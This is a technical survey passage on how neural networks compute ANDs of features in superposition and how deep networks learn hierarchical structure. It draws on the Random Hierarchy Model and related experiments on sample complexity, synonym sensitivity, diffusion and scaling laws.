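So far, each feature has arrived on a wire of its own. Inside a network, features arrive as overlapping directions, so the layer first has to read them. Hänni and colleagues say that features f₁ to f_m are linearly represented with error ε in the activations a(x) if each feature has a list of weights rₖ such that

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

for every input x. This is stricter than requiring a cut-off that separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. Suppose a feature's readings range from 1 to 10 when it is present and from −10 to 0 when it is absent. A cut-off works perfectly, but one present feature can contribute 10 to a sum, while two together might contribute only 2. Hänni and colleagues prove that some pairs of features pass the weaker test even though no MLP layer makes their AND separable.

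They also assume that at most s features are active on any input, where s is much smaller than m. A single feature can still be dense, but the average density is low. With s = 3 and 1,000 features, it is at most 0.3%.

Small errors can grow from layer to layer in a deep network. If each layer doubled an error of 0.01, the error would pass 0.5 after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer. This layer has fewer neurons than there are features, so it can't correct the features one by one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the construction as using random three-valued weights and a rounding step. If the weights are −1, 0 and 1, a weighted sum of present and absent features should be a whole number, so rounding removes small errors from many features at once.

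With these corrections, a network with d neurons per layer can emulate a circuit with about d^(3/2) gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 neurons, d^(3/2) is a million. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit, and the result holds for almost all inputs that keep at most s features active at every stage. Shi and colleagues note that the supporting argument is only a proof sketch with draft material.

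A rough calculation gives the same exponent. A neuron that receives qm features adds up qm readings. Each reading is off by about 1/√d in a random direction, so the total error is about √(qm/d). With q near 1/√d, this error stays small only while m is well below d^(3/2).

### A near-quadratic limit

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to show a limit on what any such network could do. If one architecture has to handle N different tasks, each task needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂N bits. For example, specifying one reordering of a million features takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would need at least 1,500 neurons on each side.

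The same argument shows that computing a chosen list of m ANDs takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, so d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d of them. Representing m features can take far fewer neurons, on the order of log m. The limit on computation holds for any activation function, even if the outputs are wrong on a minority of inputs. The limit is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

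The limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. Hänni and colleagues' first layer can do better without contradicting the limit because it computes one fixed list, all pairs. The count for that layer also excludes the weights that read off each AND.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit. It computes any list of m ANDs exactly with about √m · log m neurons, provided that at most two inputs are active:

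1. Each input feature has a code, which is a small random set of neurons that are on when the feature is active.
2. To read a feature, the network averages the neurons in its code. An inactive feature reads slightly above zero if its code overlaps with an active one.
3. Each AND has a new code of its own, and the network sends both of its inputs to the neurons in that code, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU compute the AND.
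4. The network averages over that code, writes the result in the next layer's code, and applies a threshold that turns small values into 0 and values near 1 into 1.

The weights for reading and rewriting features multiply into d × d matrices, so the network never needs a separate neuron for each feature. Adler and Shavit separately handle inputs that take part in very many ANDs, which would otherwise cause too much overlap.

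The threshold is essential because a linear readout always leaves some error. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that if a present feature reads 1, the average squared interference between features is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.0009, so a typical reading is off by about 0.03 for each active feature. A linear readout can't recover the features' exact strengths, but a threshold can recover which ones are present. If the errors at each layer stay below the threshold, it removes them completely and they don't carry over to the next layer, however deep the network is.

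This also explains the near-quadratic capacity. Suppose each code has 20 neurons and two features are active. With m features and d neurons, each neuron belongs to 20m/d codes and the readout of an inactive feature averages 40/d, so the noise reaching a neuron averages 800m/d². If the noise may be at most 1/4, the network can handle d²/3,200 features, which is about 31,000 for 10,000 neurons and 3.1 million for 100,000. With fewer than 3,200 neurons, this estimate gives fewer features than neurons. Larger networks also need longer codes to limit chance overlaps, which lowers the capacity by logarithmic factors.

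### What goes wrong with dense features

In the random groups, interference grows with the number of active features. With q = 0.1 and five features active, the readout for a pair with both members present averages 1.3. With fifteen active, the readout for a pair with only one member present averages 1.4, so no single cut-off can separate the two cases.

A smaller q would reduce the average error, but the layer would then need more neurons to have enough for each pair. Keeping the average error at 1/4 with 100 neurons per pair takes 1,600(s − 1)² neurons. The table shows the number of neurons needed for 1,000 features.

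| Active features | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 129,600 |
| 19 | 518,400 |
| 100 | 15.7 million |

Using a separate neuron for each AND takes 499,500 neurons, regardless of how many features are active. In this example, sharing neurons therefore stops reducing the number needed once the average density reaches about 2%.

The exact construction is affected more, because allowing s active inputs multiplies the number of neurons in Adler and Shavit's network by about s · 2ˢ · log m, and s · 2ˢ is 8 for two active inputs but 10,240 for ten. This may be partly due to their method, but there is reason to doubt that any method could avoid the problem. Computing arbitrary ANDs in a single layer with somewhat fewer neurons than ANDs, without assuming sparsity, would disprove the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. The conjecture is a widely used but unproven assumption about how long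 it takes to find two binary vectors that have no 1 in common.

The results must also be sparse for later layers to use them. Each AND is active less often than its inputs, but there are so many more ANDs than inputs that the total number active can grow. If ten features are active, 45 of their pairs are active, and a second layer that computed the AND of every pair of those would have 990 active outputs. A deep network that computes in superposition can therefore form only some of the possible combinations.

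Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks is sparse. A network could perhaps process dense features, such as those behind the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, in separate neurons and let sparse features share the rest, but these constructions don't cover that case.

### Reading codes from the signs of weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) examined small trained networks to find out whether training produces such codes. One network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network learned to output "true" if both inputs in any pair were on.

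Their theory, feature channel coding, predicts that the two inputs of an AND will have positive weights to the same set of neurons, which serves as the code for that AND. In every hidden neuron that pushes the output towards "true", the two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Inputs 3 and 11 therefore reinforce each other in six neurons, while inputs 3 and 9, which aren't a pair, do so in only two.

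Neurons that push the output towards "false" tended to have opposite signs for the two members of a pair. They respond when one member is on without the other, which helps cancel false alarms.

Adler and colleagues recovered the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. They ignored the weights' signs and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This worked almost perfectly whenever the network was trained on enough data to predict well. The result is strong evidence that the weights contain the pairing, but the method looks for pairs, so it relies on knowing what kind of formula the network had learned.

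The network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so each AND could have had its own neuron. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't explain why the network's codes overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because many more solutions have them than don't, but they haven't proved this.

Adler and colleagues also tested how many ANDs a network could learn. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and were trained on formulas with 2 to 64 clauses, each an AND of four inputs. Training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. They attribute this to a packing limit, since a layer can hold only so many codes before they overlap too much. They think such limits could help explain scaling laws, which describe how networks' performance improves with size.

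However, this result amounts to only about one AND per neuron, while the theory gives a near-quadratic capacity. The networks may be too small, since the estimate with 20-neuron codes gave no advantage below 3,200 neurons. The biases also fit the packing account poorly. The theory predicts negative biases in the neurons that push towards "true", but these biases became less common at around 15 to 20 clauses in networks of all three sizes, while the number of clauses at which errors began depended on size.

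### Dense circuits and sparse codes from training

Training can also produce a quite different solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task that Hänni and colleagues had studied, usually with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Each input had its own wire, and a separate readout layer produced the AND of every pair. Every neuron received all the inputs, rather than a small selection, and each input had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

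For any pair of inputs, this creates four kinds of neuron. The table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs.

| Kind of neuron | Neither input on | Only x₁ on | Only x₂ on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight 0.1 for both | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B: 0.1 for x₁, −0.25 for x₂ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 for x₁, 0.1 for x₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D: weight −0.25 for both | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
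| Readout: 4(A − B − C + D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons of each kind. Every neuron contributes to every AND, even when the network has enough neurons to give each AND its own.

Newgas estimates that the error variance is proportional to s²/d in the dense circuit and to s/(√d · log²m) in the sparse construction, so the dense circuit is better when s is small compared with √d/log²m. The estimate relies on several unproven approximations and applies to large networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse construction would connect each neuron to about two-thirds of the inputs (q ≈ 0.67). The experiment therefore can't show which solution training would find at sizes where the sparse construction connects each neuron to only a small fraction of the inputs.

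The first layer may not have needed to learn much. When Newgas froze it at random weights and trained only the readout, a similar pattern appeared. Learning the first layer's weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The dense circuit depends on sparse inputs. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, some networks added the two inputs in a pair instead of computing their AND, especially networks with no more neurons than inputs.

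Training has produced sparse codes on a different task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with two active on average. When they penalised squared errors, the network computed the ReLU perfectly for half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the errors, it computed all 100 about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each input.

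The change makes sense because a higher power gives more weight to large errors. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one of two outputs or an error of 0.75 on both. The single error has a lower sum of squares (1 against 1.13), but the two smaller errors have a lower sum of fourth powers (0.63 against 1).

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codes by moving one input's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another input's code. In every case, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. The codes resemble the sparse ones in Hänni and colleagues' theory, but the network computes continuous values instead of ANDs, has only one hidden layer and produces outputs that are about a fifth too low.

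In an earlier version of this experiment, described by Shi and colleagues, a network trained with squared error beat the solution that ignores half the inputs. The network seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons, which was taken as a sign of computation in superposition. Later work found that the setup had accidentally mixed the inputs into the target outputs, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed this mixing.

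### Evidence from larger networks

Borobia and colleagues provide data from larger models, but only on how directions overlap. They calculated the interference under the best linear readout for 24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 tables of MLP weights, from models including Qwen3-8B. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, so being close to the minimum doesn't show that a network has learned an efficient arrangement. All 40 of the released dictionaries and weight tables had more interference than random directions, by roughly 0.5% to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess in the trained version seems to come from what the model learned.

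The hand-built constructions use random codes, but these results suggest that trained models arrange their features less evenly. The results don't rule out computation in superposition, because they cover how features are stored, not which ones a layer combines.

Language models show hints of such computation. Gurnee and colleagues found that groups of neurons in early layers jointly detect phrases such as "social security". This is the closest match, since recognising a two-word phrase is an AND of two words. Hänni and colleagues also cite experiments on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output. They call this weak evidence of error correction. A network could be stable for other reasons, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards.

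The counting limit applies to both trained and hand-built networks if the task and the precision of the weights meet its assumptions. The constructions describe only possible mechanisms, and the small trained networks have used overlapping codes, dense circuits or neither, depending on the task and the penalty. Nobody has yet traced codes like these through several layers of a large model and shown that later layers use the ANDs. Probes alone can't show this, because they can read ANDs even when the weights are random. Researchers would have to change the activity in one code and check whether the features computed from it change as predicted.

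## How does a deep network find the levels of a hierarchy from examples?

The constructions for computing in superposition start from a known list of combinations, but a network in training has no such list. An image classifier gets photographs with labels such as "dog" or "car", but no labels for the eyes, wheels and edges in them. Researchers can't easily check whether a network has found the right intermediate features in photographs, because nobody knows exactly what those are. So they also train networks on artificial data whose hierarchy they chose.

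In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues designed the Random Hierarchy Model to study how deep networks learn a hierarchy from examples. They found that a deep network can learn the hierarchy from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs if small parts of the input are statistically related to the class.

### Rules and synonyms

The model produces strings of symbols, and each string belongs to a class. Five numbers define a task:

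- n_c is the number of classes.
- L is the number of levels of rules between the class and the string.
- s is the number of lower-level symbols that replace each higher-level one.
- v is the number of different symbols at each level.
- m is the number of different groups of s symbols that can stand for the same higher-level symbol. These groups are synonyms.

To produce an example, the model picks a class and replaces it with one of its m groups, chosen at random. It then replaces each symbol in that group with one of its own m groups, and so on for L levels. The result is a string of d = s^L symbols. The network receives the string and the class, but none of the symbols in between.

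The researchers draw the rules at random once for each task. The only restriction is that no group may stand for two different symbols. Each of the v symbols needs m groups, and there are v^s possible groups, so m can be at most v^(s−1).

Here is a small invented set of rules with two levels and two synonyms per symbol.

| Symbol | Synonyms |
|---|---|
| p | ab, ca |
| q | bb, ac |
| r | ba, cc |
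| Class 1 | pq, rp |
| Class 2 | qq, pr |

The strings "abac" and "cabb" both read as pq, so they belong to class 1, even though they differ in every position. But "abcc", which differs from "abac" in only one position, belongs to class 2. Comparing strings symbol by symbol is therefore a poor way to guess the class. A learner has to discover that "ab" and "ca" both stand for p.

### A case with 16.8 million inputs

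Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues studied one case in detail, with L = 3, s = 2 and v = m = n_c = 8. Each string has eight symbols. Producing one takes a choice of class and then 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of rule, each with eight options, so there are 8⁸ possible strings, or about 16.8 million. The researchers' formula for the number of training examples that a deep network needs is

P* = n_c m^L

which gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one string in every 4,096. A fourth level would raise the number of possible strings to about 281 trillion, but the number of examples needed only to 32,768.

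The same case also shows how density behaves in a perfect hierarchy. Suppose each layer of a network used a one-hot code. At each position, this code has one entry for every possible symbol, and only the entry for the symbol that is present is set to 1.

| Level | Positions | Entries in the code | Active entries | Active share | Strings with a given symbol anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 64 | 8 | 1/8 | 66% |
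| 2 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 1/8 | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 1/8 | 23% |
| Class | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 12.5% |

The number of active symbols halves at each level, but so does the size of the code, so the active share stays at 1/8. AND and OR balance again, because a particular pair of symbols has a probability of 1/64, but any of eight pairs can represent the same higher-level symbol, which gives 8/64 = 1/8. The density of a symbol falls with depth only if we count whole strings instead of positions. A network could therefore recover every level of this hierarchy without activation sparsity changing from layer to layer.

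### Finding synonyms by counting

A learner can find synonyms by counting how often each group appears in each class. In the small example, "ab" and "ca" each begin a quarter of the strings in class 1 and a quarter of those in class 2. The pairs "ba" and "cc" each begin a quarter of the strings in class 1 and none in class 2, and "bb" and "ac" do the reverse. From these counts, the learner can sort the six pairs correctly into p, r and q without knowing the rules.

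With only a few examples, chance differences hide this pattern. The formula for P* comes from finding the number of examples at which the real differences between groups become as large as the chance ones.

The real differences are the signal. In the case with 8⁸ strings, three choices lead from a class to the first pair of symbols, one at each level. That makes 8³ = 512 routes to 64 possible pairs, or eight routes per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number of routes to a pair varies by roughly √8 ≈ 2.8, which is 35% of the average. In general, the relative size of the signal is

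√(mv / m^L).

The chance differences are the noise. With P training examples, a given pair begins about P/(n_c m v) examples of a given class. For P = 4,096 that is again eight, with a chance variation of about √8, or 35%. In general, the relative noise is

√(n_c m v / P).

The signal and the noise are equal when P = n_c m^L. With ten times as many examples, the noise would fall to 11%, and synonyms would be easy to tell apart from other pairs. The vocabulary size v does not appear in this formula because a larger vocabulary raises the signal and the noise by the same factor.

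This short version treats the routes as independent. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues also give a longer calculation that doesn't assume this and gets the same formula when m and n_c are large.

### What one training step does

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can do this counting implicitly. The researchers analysed a network with one hidden layer that receives only the first group of symbols, with a separate input entry for every possible group. All the weights into the hidden neurons start at 1. Each neuron also has a fixed random weight a_α towards each class α. After one training step, a neuron's weight for the group μ changes in proportion to

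Σ_α a_α [ N(μ, α)/P − N(μ)/(n_c P) ]

where N(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α that begin with μ, and N(μ) is the number in all classes together.

Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 examples, and one neuron has a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = −1. A pair that begins 30 examples of class 1 and 10 of class 2 gets a change of 0.015. Its synonym, which begins 29 and 11, gets 0.0135, and an unrelated pair that begins 12 and 28 gets −0.012. The neuron now responds almost equally to the two synonyms, and with more examples the remaining difference shrinks towards zero.

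Once a network has grouped the lowest-level synonyms, the remaining problem has one level fewer. By the same formula, the next level needs only n_c m^(L−1) examples, or 512 in the case above. The bottom level therefore needs the most class-labeled examples, and a training set large enough to learn it is also sufficient for the levels above.

Explicitly clustering similar neuron responses after each training step would reduce the estimated number of examples further, to √n_c · m^L, or about 1,450. In tests on three-level tasks, alternating training steps with clustering reduced the number of examples needed by about the predicted factor. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training can match this.

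The one-step calculation covers only the bottom level of the hierarchy, in a simplified network. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) has since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the levels one after another. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) gives a guarantee for an algorithm that turns each level's clusters into the next level's symbols.

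### Shallow, deep and lazy networks

Experiments with complete networks agreed with the formula. As the training set grew, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy. The number of examples they needed to cut the error to a tenth of the chance level closely followed n_c m^L across different vocabularies and numbers of levels.

These networks had an advantage because their filters covered exactly the groups of symbols that the rules had produced. Deep fully connected networks had no information about how the symbols were grouped, and on tasks with s = 2 they needed about 2^L times as many examples. For three levels, they needed about eight times as many, which was still a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

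Networks with a single hidden layer did far worse. On two-level tasks, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible strings, even though the error only had to fall to 70% of the chance level.

Depth alone wasn't enough either. In the lazy regime, a network's large width and the scaling of its weights mean that its features hardly change during training, so it only learns how to combine the random features it started with. Lazy convolutional networks of the right depth could use the relation between individual groups and the class, as ordinary networks do, so the two did about equally well with small training sets. But the lazy networks couldn't build the next level on top of that relation, and they still made many errors after training on nearly all the possible strings.

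The hierarchy is the only structure a network can use in this task, and several common explanations of why deep learning works don't apply. In the case with 8⁸ strings, every possible string occurs, so the data don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the task isn't smooth. The class also depends on all eight positions.

### Which layer ignores which synonyms

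To find out whether the layers match the levels, the researchers replaced groups of symbols with random synonyms and measured how much each layer's representation changed. The synonymic sensitivity of layer k to exchanges at level l is

S = (average squared change in layer k after the exchange) / (average squared distance in layer k between two different strings).

A value of 0 means that swapping synonyms leaves the layer's representation unchanged, and a value near 1 means that it changes the representation about as much as switching to an unrelated string.

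In the case with 8⁸ strings, layer 2 of a trained network became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, layer 3 to swaps one level up, and layer 4 to swaps at the top. Grouping the lowest-level synonyms takes two layers because the first layer's weights apply to single symbols, and a single weighted sum usually can't give the same value to all pairs of symbols that are synonyms of each other.

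All three kinds of insensitivity appeared at about the same training set size, where the test error also fell. This fits the argument that the bottom level is the bottleneck.

This is more direct evidence for a part-whole hierarchy than pictures of what individual neurons respond to, because the researchers knew the correct hierarchy in advance. But the evidence is about whole layers, and a layer could ignore synonyms with either a sparse code or a dense one, so it doesn't show which kind of code the network uses.

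### When parts don't predict the class

The researchers also built a version of the task in which every group of symbols was equally common in every class, at every level, so counting groups was useless. Convolutional networks with the right depth and filters stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, particularly with more than two symbols per level.

The simplest task of this kind is parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on. It has compositional sparsity, so a deep network with suitable weights could compute it easily by combining the inputs in pairs. But any incomplete set of inputs takes each pattern of values equally often whether the answer is yes or no, so gradient descent has no partial correlation with the answer to build on. A function made of a few simple steps is therefore learnable only if its parts also partly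 predict the answer on their own.

In the Random Hierarchy Model, this relation arises by chance from the random rules. Parts of real objects are probably much more informative, since a wheel makes "car" far more likely than "dog". This suggests photographs could be easier to learn from than the model's strings, at least in this respect.

### A rough estimate for CIFAR-10

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, they estimated that a network would need between 1,250 and about 34,000 examples. They consider this range comparable to what modern networks need, and trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 to compare.

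This is weak support for the theory, because nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in photographs. With two levels instead of three, the same range of m gives 250 to 2,250 examples, and with four levels it gives about 6,000 to 500,000. Almost any result would fit one of these ranges. The researchers offer the formula as an order-of-magnitude rule of thumb.

The comparison is useful mainly for how slowly the estimate grows. If the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of pixels, no realistic collection of photographs would be large enough.

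### Adding empty space

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if its ears move slightly, but the strings in the Random Hierarchy Model have no empty positions that would let features move in this way. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Umberto Tomasini and Matthieu Wyart therefore added uninformative symbols to create the Sparse Random Hierarchy Model. In the main version, each informative symbol sits at a random place in a block of s₀ + 1 positions, and the other s₀ are empty. An empty position produces only empty positions at the next level down. The input grows to (s(s₀ + 1))^L positions, of which only s^L carry information.

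"Sparse" here means spatially sparse: informative symbols fill only some of the positions. With L = 3, s = 2 and s₀ = 1, they fill 8 of 64 positions in the input, 4 of 16 one level up, 2 of 4 at the next level, and the single position of the class, so the share of filled positions rises from 12.5% to 100%. By this measure, an ideal hierarchical code for this data would become denser with depth, whereas in the standard picture codes become sparser.

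The empty positions also raise the number of training examples needed. The increase depends on whether the network shares its weights between positions, as convolutional networks do. For networks that don't, the number grows as

(s₀ + 1)^L n_c m^L

and for convolutional networks it grows as

(s₀ + 1)² n_c m^L.

With three levels and three empty positions for each informative one, the increase is 64-fold without weight sharing and 16-fold with it.

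Tomasini and Wyart can explain the formula for networks without weight sharing. In these networks, each first-layer weight connects to just one position, which is informative in only a fraction 1/(s₀ + 1)^L of the examples. The other examples contribute nothing to the weight's first training step, so the network needs (s₀ + 1)^L times as many. With weight sharing, each weight receives input from many positions, so the number of examples needed should depend less on the number of levels. But they observed the square in the weight-sharing formula without being able to derive it, and their experiments mainly covered two and three levels. At two levels the two formulas grow equally fast with s₀, so the evidence that they differ comes mostly from the three-level results.

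### Small shifts and synonyms

Tomasini and Wyart also wanted to explain an earlier finding that, on CIFAR-10, networks whose output changes less when an image is slightly deformed tend to make fewer errors. They therefore measured how much a layer's representation changed when they moved the informative symbols within their blocks, and compared this with the change when they exchanged synonyms.

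Networks became insensitive to both at about the same training set size at which they learned the task. This held for convolutional networks, fully connected networks, networks without weight sharing, and common designs such as VGG and ResNet. The exact agreement is weaker evidence than the shared trend, since the researchers adjusted the thresholds for "insensitive" to suit the shape of the curves.

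The explanation follows from the counting argument. If "ab" and "ca" are synonyms, then "a_b_", "_ab_", "c__a" (where _ is an empty position) and every other spaced version also come from the same higher-level symbol. They all have the same relation to the class, so a network that groups inputs by this relation will group shifted versions and synonyms together. By this account, good performance and tolerance to small shifts both result from finding the hierarchy, and the tolerance doesn't cause the performance.

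### When more empty space helps

Empty positions always make the task harder if the number of levels is fixed. If the input size is fixed instead, more empty positions leave room for fewer levels, which can reduce the number of examples needed. Tomasini and Wyart find that, for networks without weight sharing, greater sparsity helps whenever the number of synonyms m exceeds √s. When s = 2, this holds for any m above one.

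The table applies their formulas to an input of 64 positions, with s = 2, m = n_c = 8 and the other constants set to 1. It includes their estimate that networks without weight sharing need a further factor of about s^(L/2).

| Empty positions per informative one | Levels | Informative share of input | Examples without weight sharing | Examples with weight sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 16.8 million | 2.1 million |
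| 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 93,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.25% | 16,000 | 8,200 |

Most of the gain comes from removing levels, each of which multiplies the requirement by m, so the comparison is between different tasks. Erasing parts of an existing photograph wouldn't produce the same gain, because its hierarchy would be just as deep.

Tomasini and Wyart could not use real photographs to test the link with synonyms, because nobody has a procedure for replacing a dog's ear with a "synonym". They suggest that diffusion models might provide one.

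### Adding noise to photographs and removing it

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added a controlled amount of noise to ImageNet photographs and had a diffusion model remove it. When they added a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Beyond a certain amount, the new image suddenly belonged to a different class but often kept small parts of the old one. For example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears.

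The Random Hierarchy Model predicts this pattern when the best possible method removes the noise. A higher-level symbol can be inferred only from the symbols below it. When noise is under a critical level, combining many uncertain symbols makes the symbol above them more certain. When noise is over that level, uncertainty grows from one level of the hierarchy to the next. With many levels, the chance of recovering the original class therefore drops abruptly as noise passes the critical level, while the chance of recovering a low-level symbol falls gradually.

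To measure this in photographs, Sclocchi and colleagues compared how each layer of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, represented 10,000 original images and their regenerated versions. Similarity in the output layer dropped sharply about halfway through the full noising process. In early layers it fell sooner but more smoothly, and after the class had changed it was higher than in the other layers. ResNets gave qualitatively the same result.

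The most informative result is that small parts survive heavy noise. One might expect such noise to destroy details first and preserve the overall content, as an earlier study of diffusion models had concluded. But the test relies on the assumption that ConvNeXt's layers run from low-level to high-level features, so it isn't independent evidence that networks form a hierarchy.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds a test with CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. When the class changed, changes in distant parts of the image became strongly correlated, as expected if one high-level change alters many parts at once.

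### Learning from the next token

Language models learn without class labels, by predicting tokens from other tokens. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) extends the Random Hierarchy Model to this task by hiding the last symbol of each string. The useful relations are now between the hidden symbol and the rest of the string. They are strongest for symbols in the same group as the hidden symbol, weaker for those in the neighbouring group, and weakest for those related to it only through the class.

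The network can use the relations across ℓ levels once the training set reaches about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)).

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, this gives about 340 examples for one level, 22,000 for two and 1.4 million for three. Each further level needs m² = 64 times as much data. Transformers trained on this task improved in steps at roughly these sizes. In a related experiment, convolutional networks also developed representations of deeper levels one after another.

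The order in which a network learns the levels depends on the task. With class labels, it learns all the levels at about the same training set size, because the smallest groups are only weakly related to the class and the network can't learn the higher levels until it has learned those groups. In next-token prediction, nearby symbols provide a strong signal about the lowest level, so the network can learn that level from far less data than the others.

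Cagnetta and Wyart used real text to test a more general consequence, that a larger training set lets a model use more distant context. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between characters t positions apart in the text fell roughly as t^(−1.4). The noise in measured correlations falls as P^(−1/2), where P is the size of the training set, so the longest usable distance should grow as P^(1/2.8). Doubling that distance would take about seven times as much text. The test losses of transformers with different context lengths levelled off as predicted, and the same approach worked for Wikipedia articles.

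Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, developed this into a prediction of how fast language models improve with more data. They used two measurements of the text. Correlations between tokens n places apart fall as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ) when the model can use n previous tokens. The part of the test loss that more data can remove should then shrink as

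P^(−γ/(2β)).

For example, if γ were 0.3 and β were 1, ten times as much text would reduce this part of the loss by about 29%. For models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA, the predicted slopes matched the measured ones well on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

These are the best quantitative tests of the theory on real data, but they have two limits. Because counting every possible context is impossible, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ (0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia) from the losses of trained language models. This means γ isn't fully independent of the models whose progress it predicts. The prediction also uses only the two rates of decline and doesn't assume a tree of hidden symbols. A hierarchy would explain why correlations fall this way, but the match doesn't show that the models have learned one.

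### What the models leave out

In the original model, the tree always has the same shape and no group of symbols is ambiguous. Real sentences vary in length and structure, and a phrase like "the complex houses" can be either a noun phrase or a noun followed by a verb. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol produce either two or three lower-level ones. With three levels, a string can then have from 8 to 27 symbols, and the learner also has to work out where each group begins and ends.

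Counting still worked. A chance pair inside a real group of three can look like a group of its own, but the relation between neighbouring symbols and the class helps distinguish such pairs from real groups. The number of examples required grew as a power of the number of rules, not exponentially with the length of the string, and experiments with convolutional networks and transformers were consistent with this. The trees still had the same number of levels along every branch, unlike those of real sentences.

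The basic model gives every synonym the same probability, but some ways of showing a dog are far more common in photographs than others. Greenspan and colleagues describe follow-up work in which a few rules at one level are very common and most are rare. The classification error then falls gradually, as a power of the number of examples, instead of dropping suddenly, probably because the network can learn the common synonyms long before it has enough examples of the rare ones. Making the frequencies unequal didn't affect how quickly next-token prediction improves.

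Shared parts are harder to add because each part in a tree belongs to exactly one whole, while the edge between a dog and a sofa is part of both outlines. The context-free rules also replace each symbol without regard to its neighbours, so they can't make a dog's two ears match unless a higher-level symbol specifies both. Sclocchi and colleagues mention another way of dividing images into levels that doesn't produce a tree, though they suspect the choice of variables could be the reason.

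The models also have no taxonomic hierarchy, except that one symbol covers several synonyms. Each position holds exactly one symbol at each level, so no general "animal" symbol is present alongside "dog". Experiments on these models therefore can't show how a network learns general features that accompany more specific ones. Sparse autoencoders tend to absorb these general features.

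## Which hierarchies can gradient descent learn?

A deep network of moderate size can represent almost any function that a computer can evaluate quickly, but gradient descent finds only some of these functions. In particular, it fails to learn hierarchies whose parts don't predict the class.

### What a deep network can represent

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, requires each step of a compositionally sparse function to use at most k values, where k stays the same however many inputs the function has. For a binary tree with eight inputs, k is 2 and there are seven steps:

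f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

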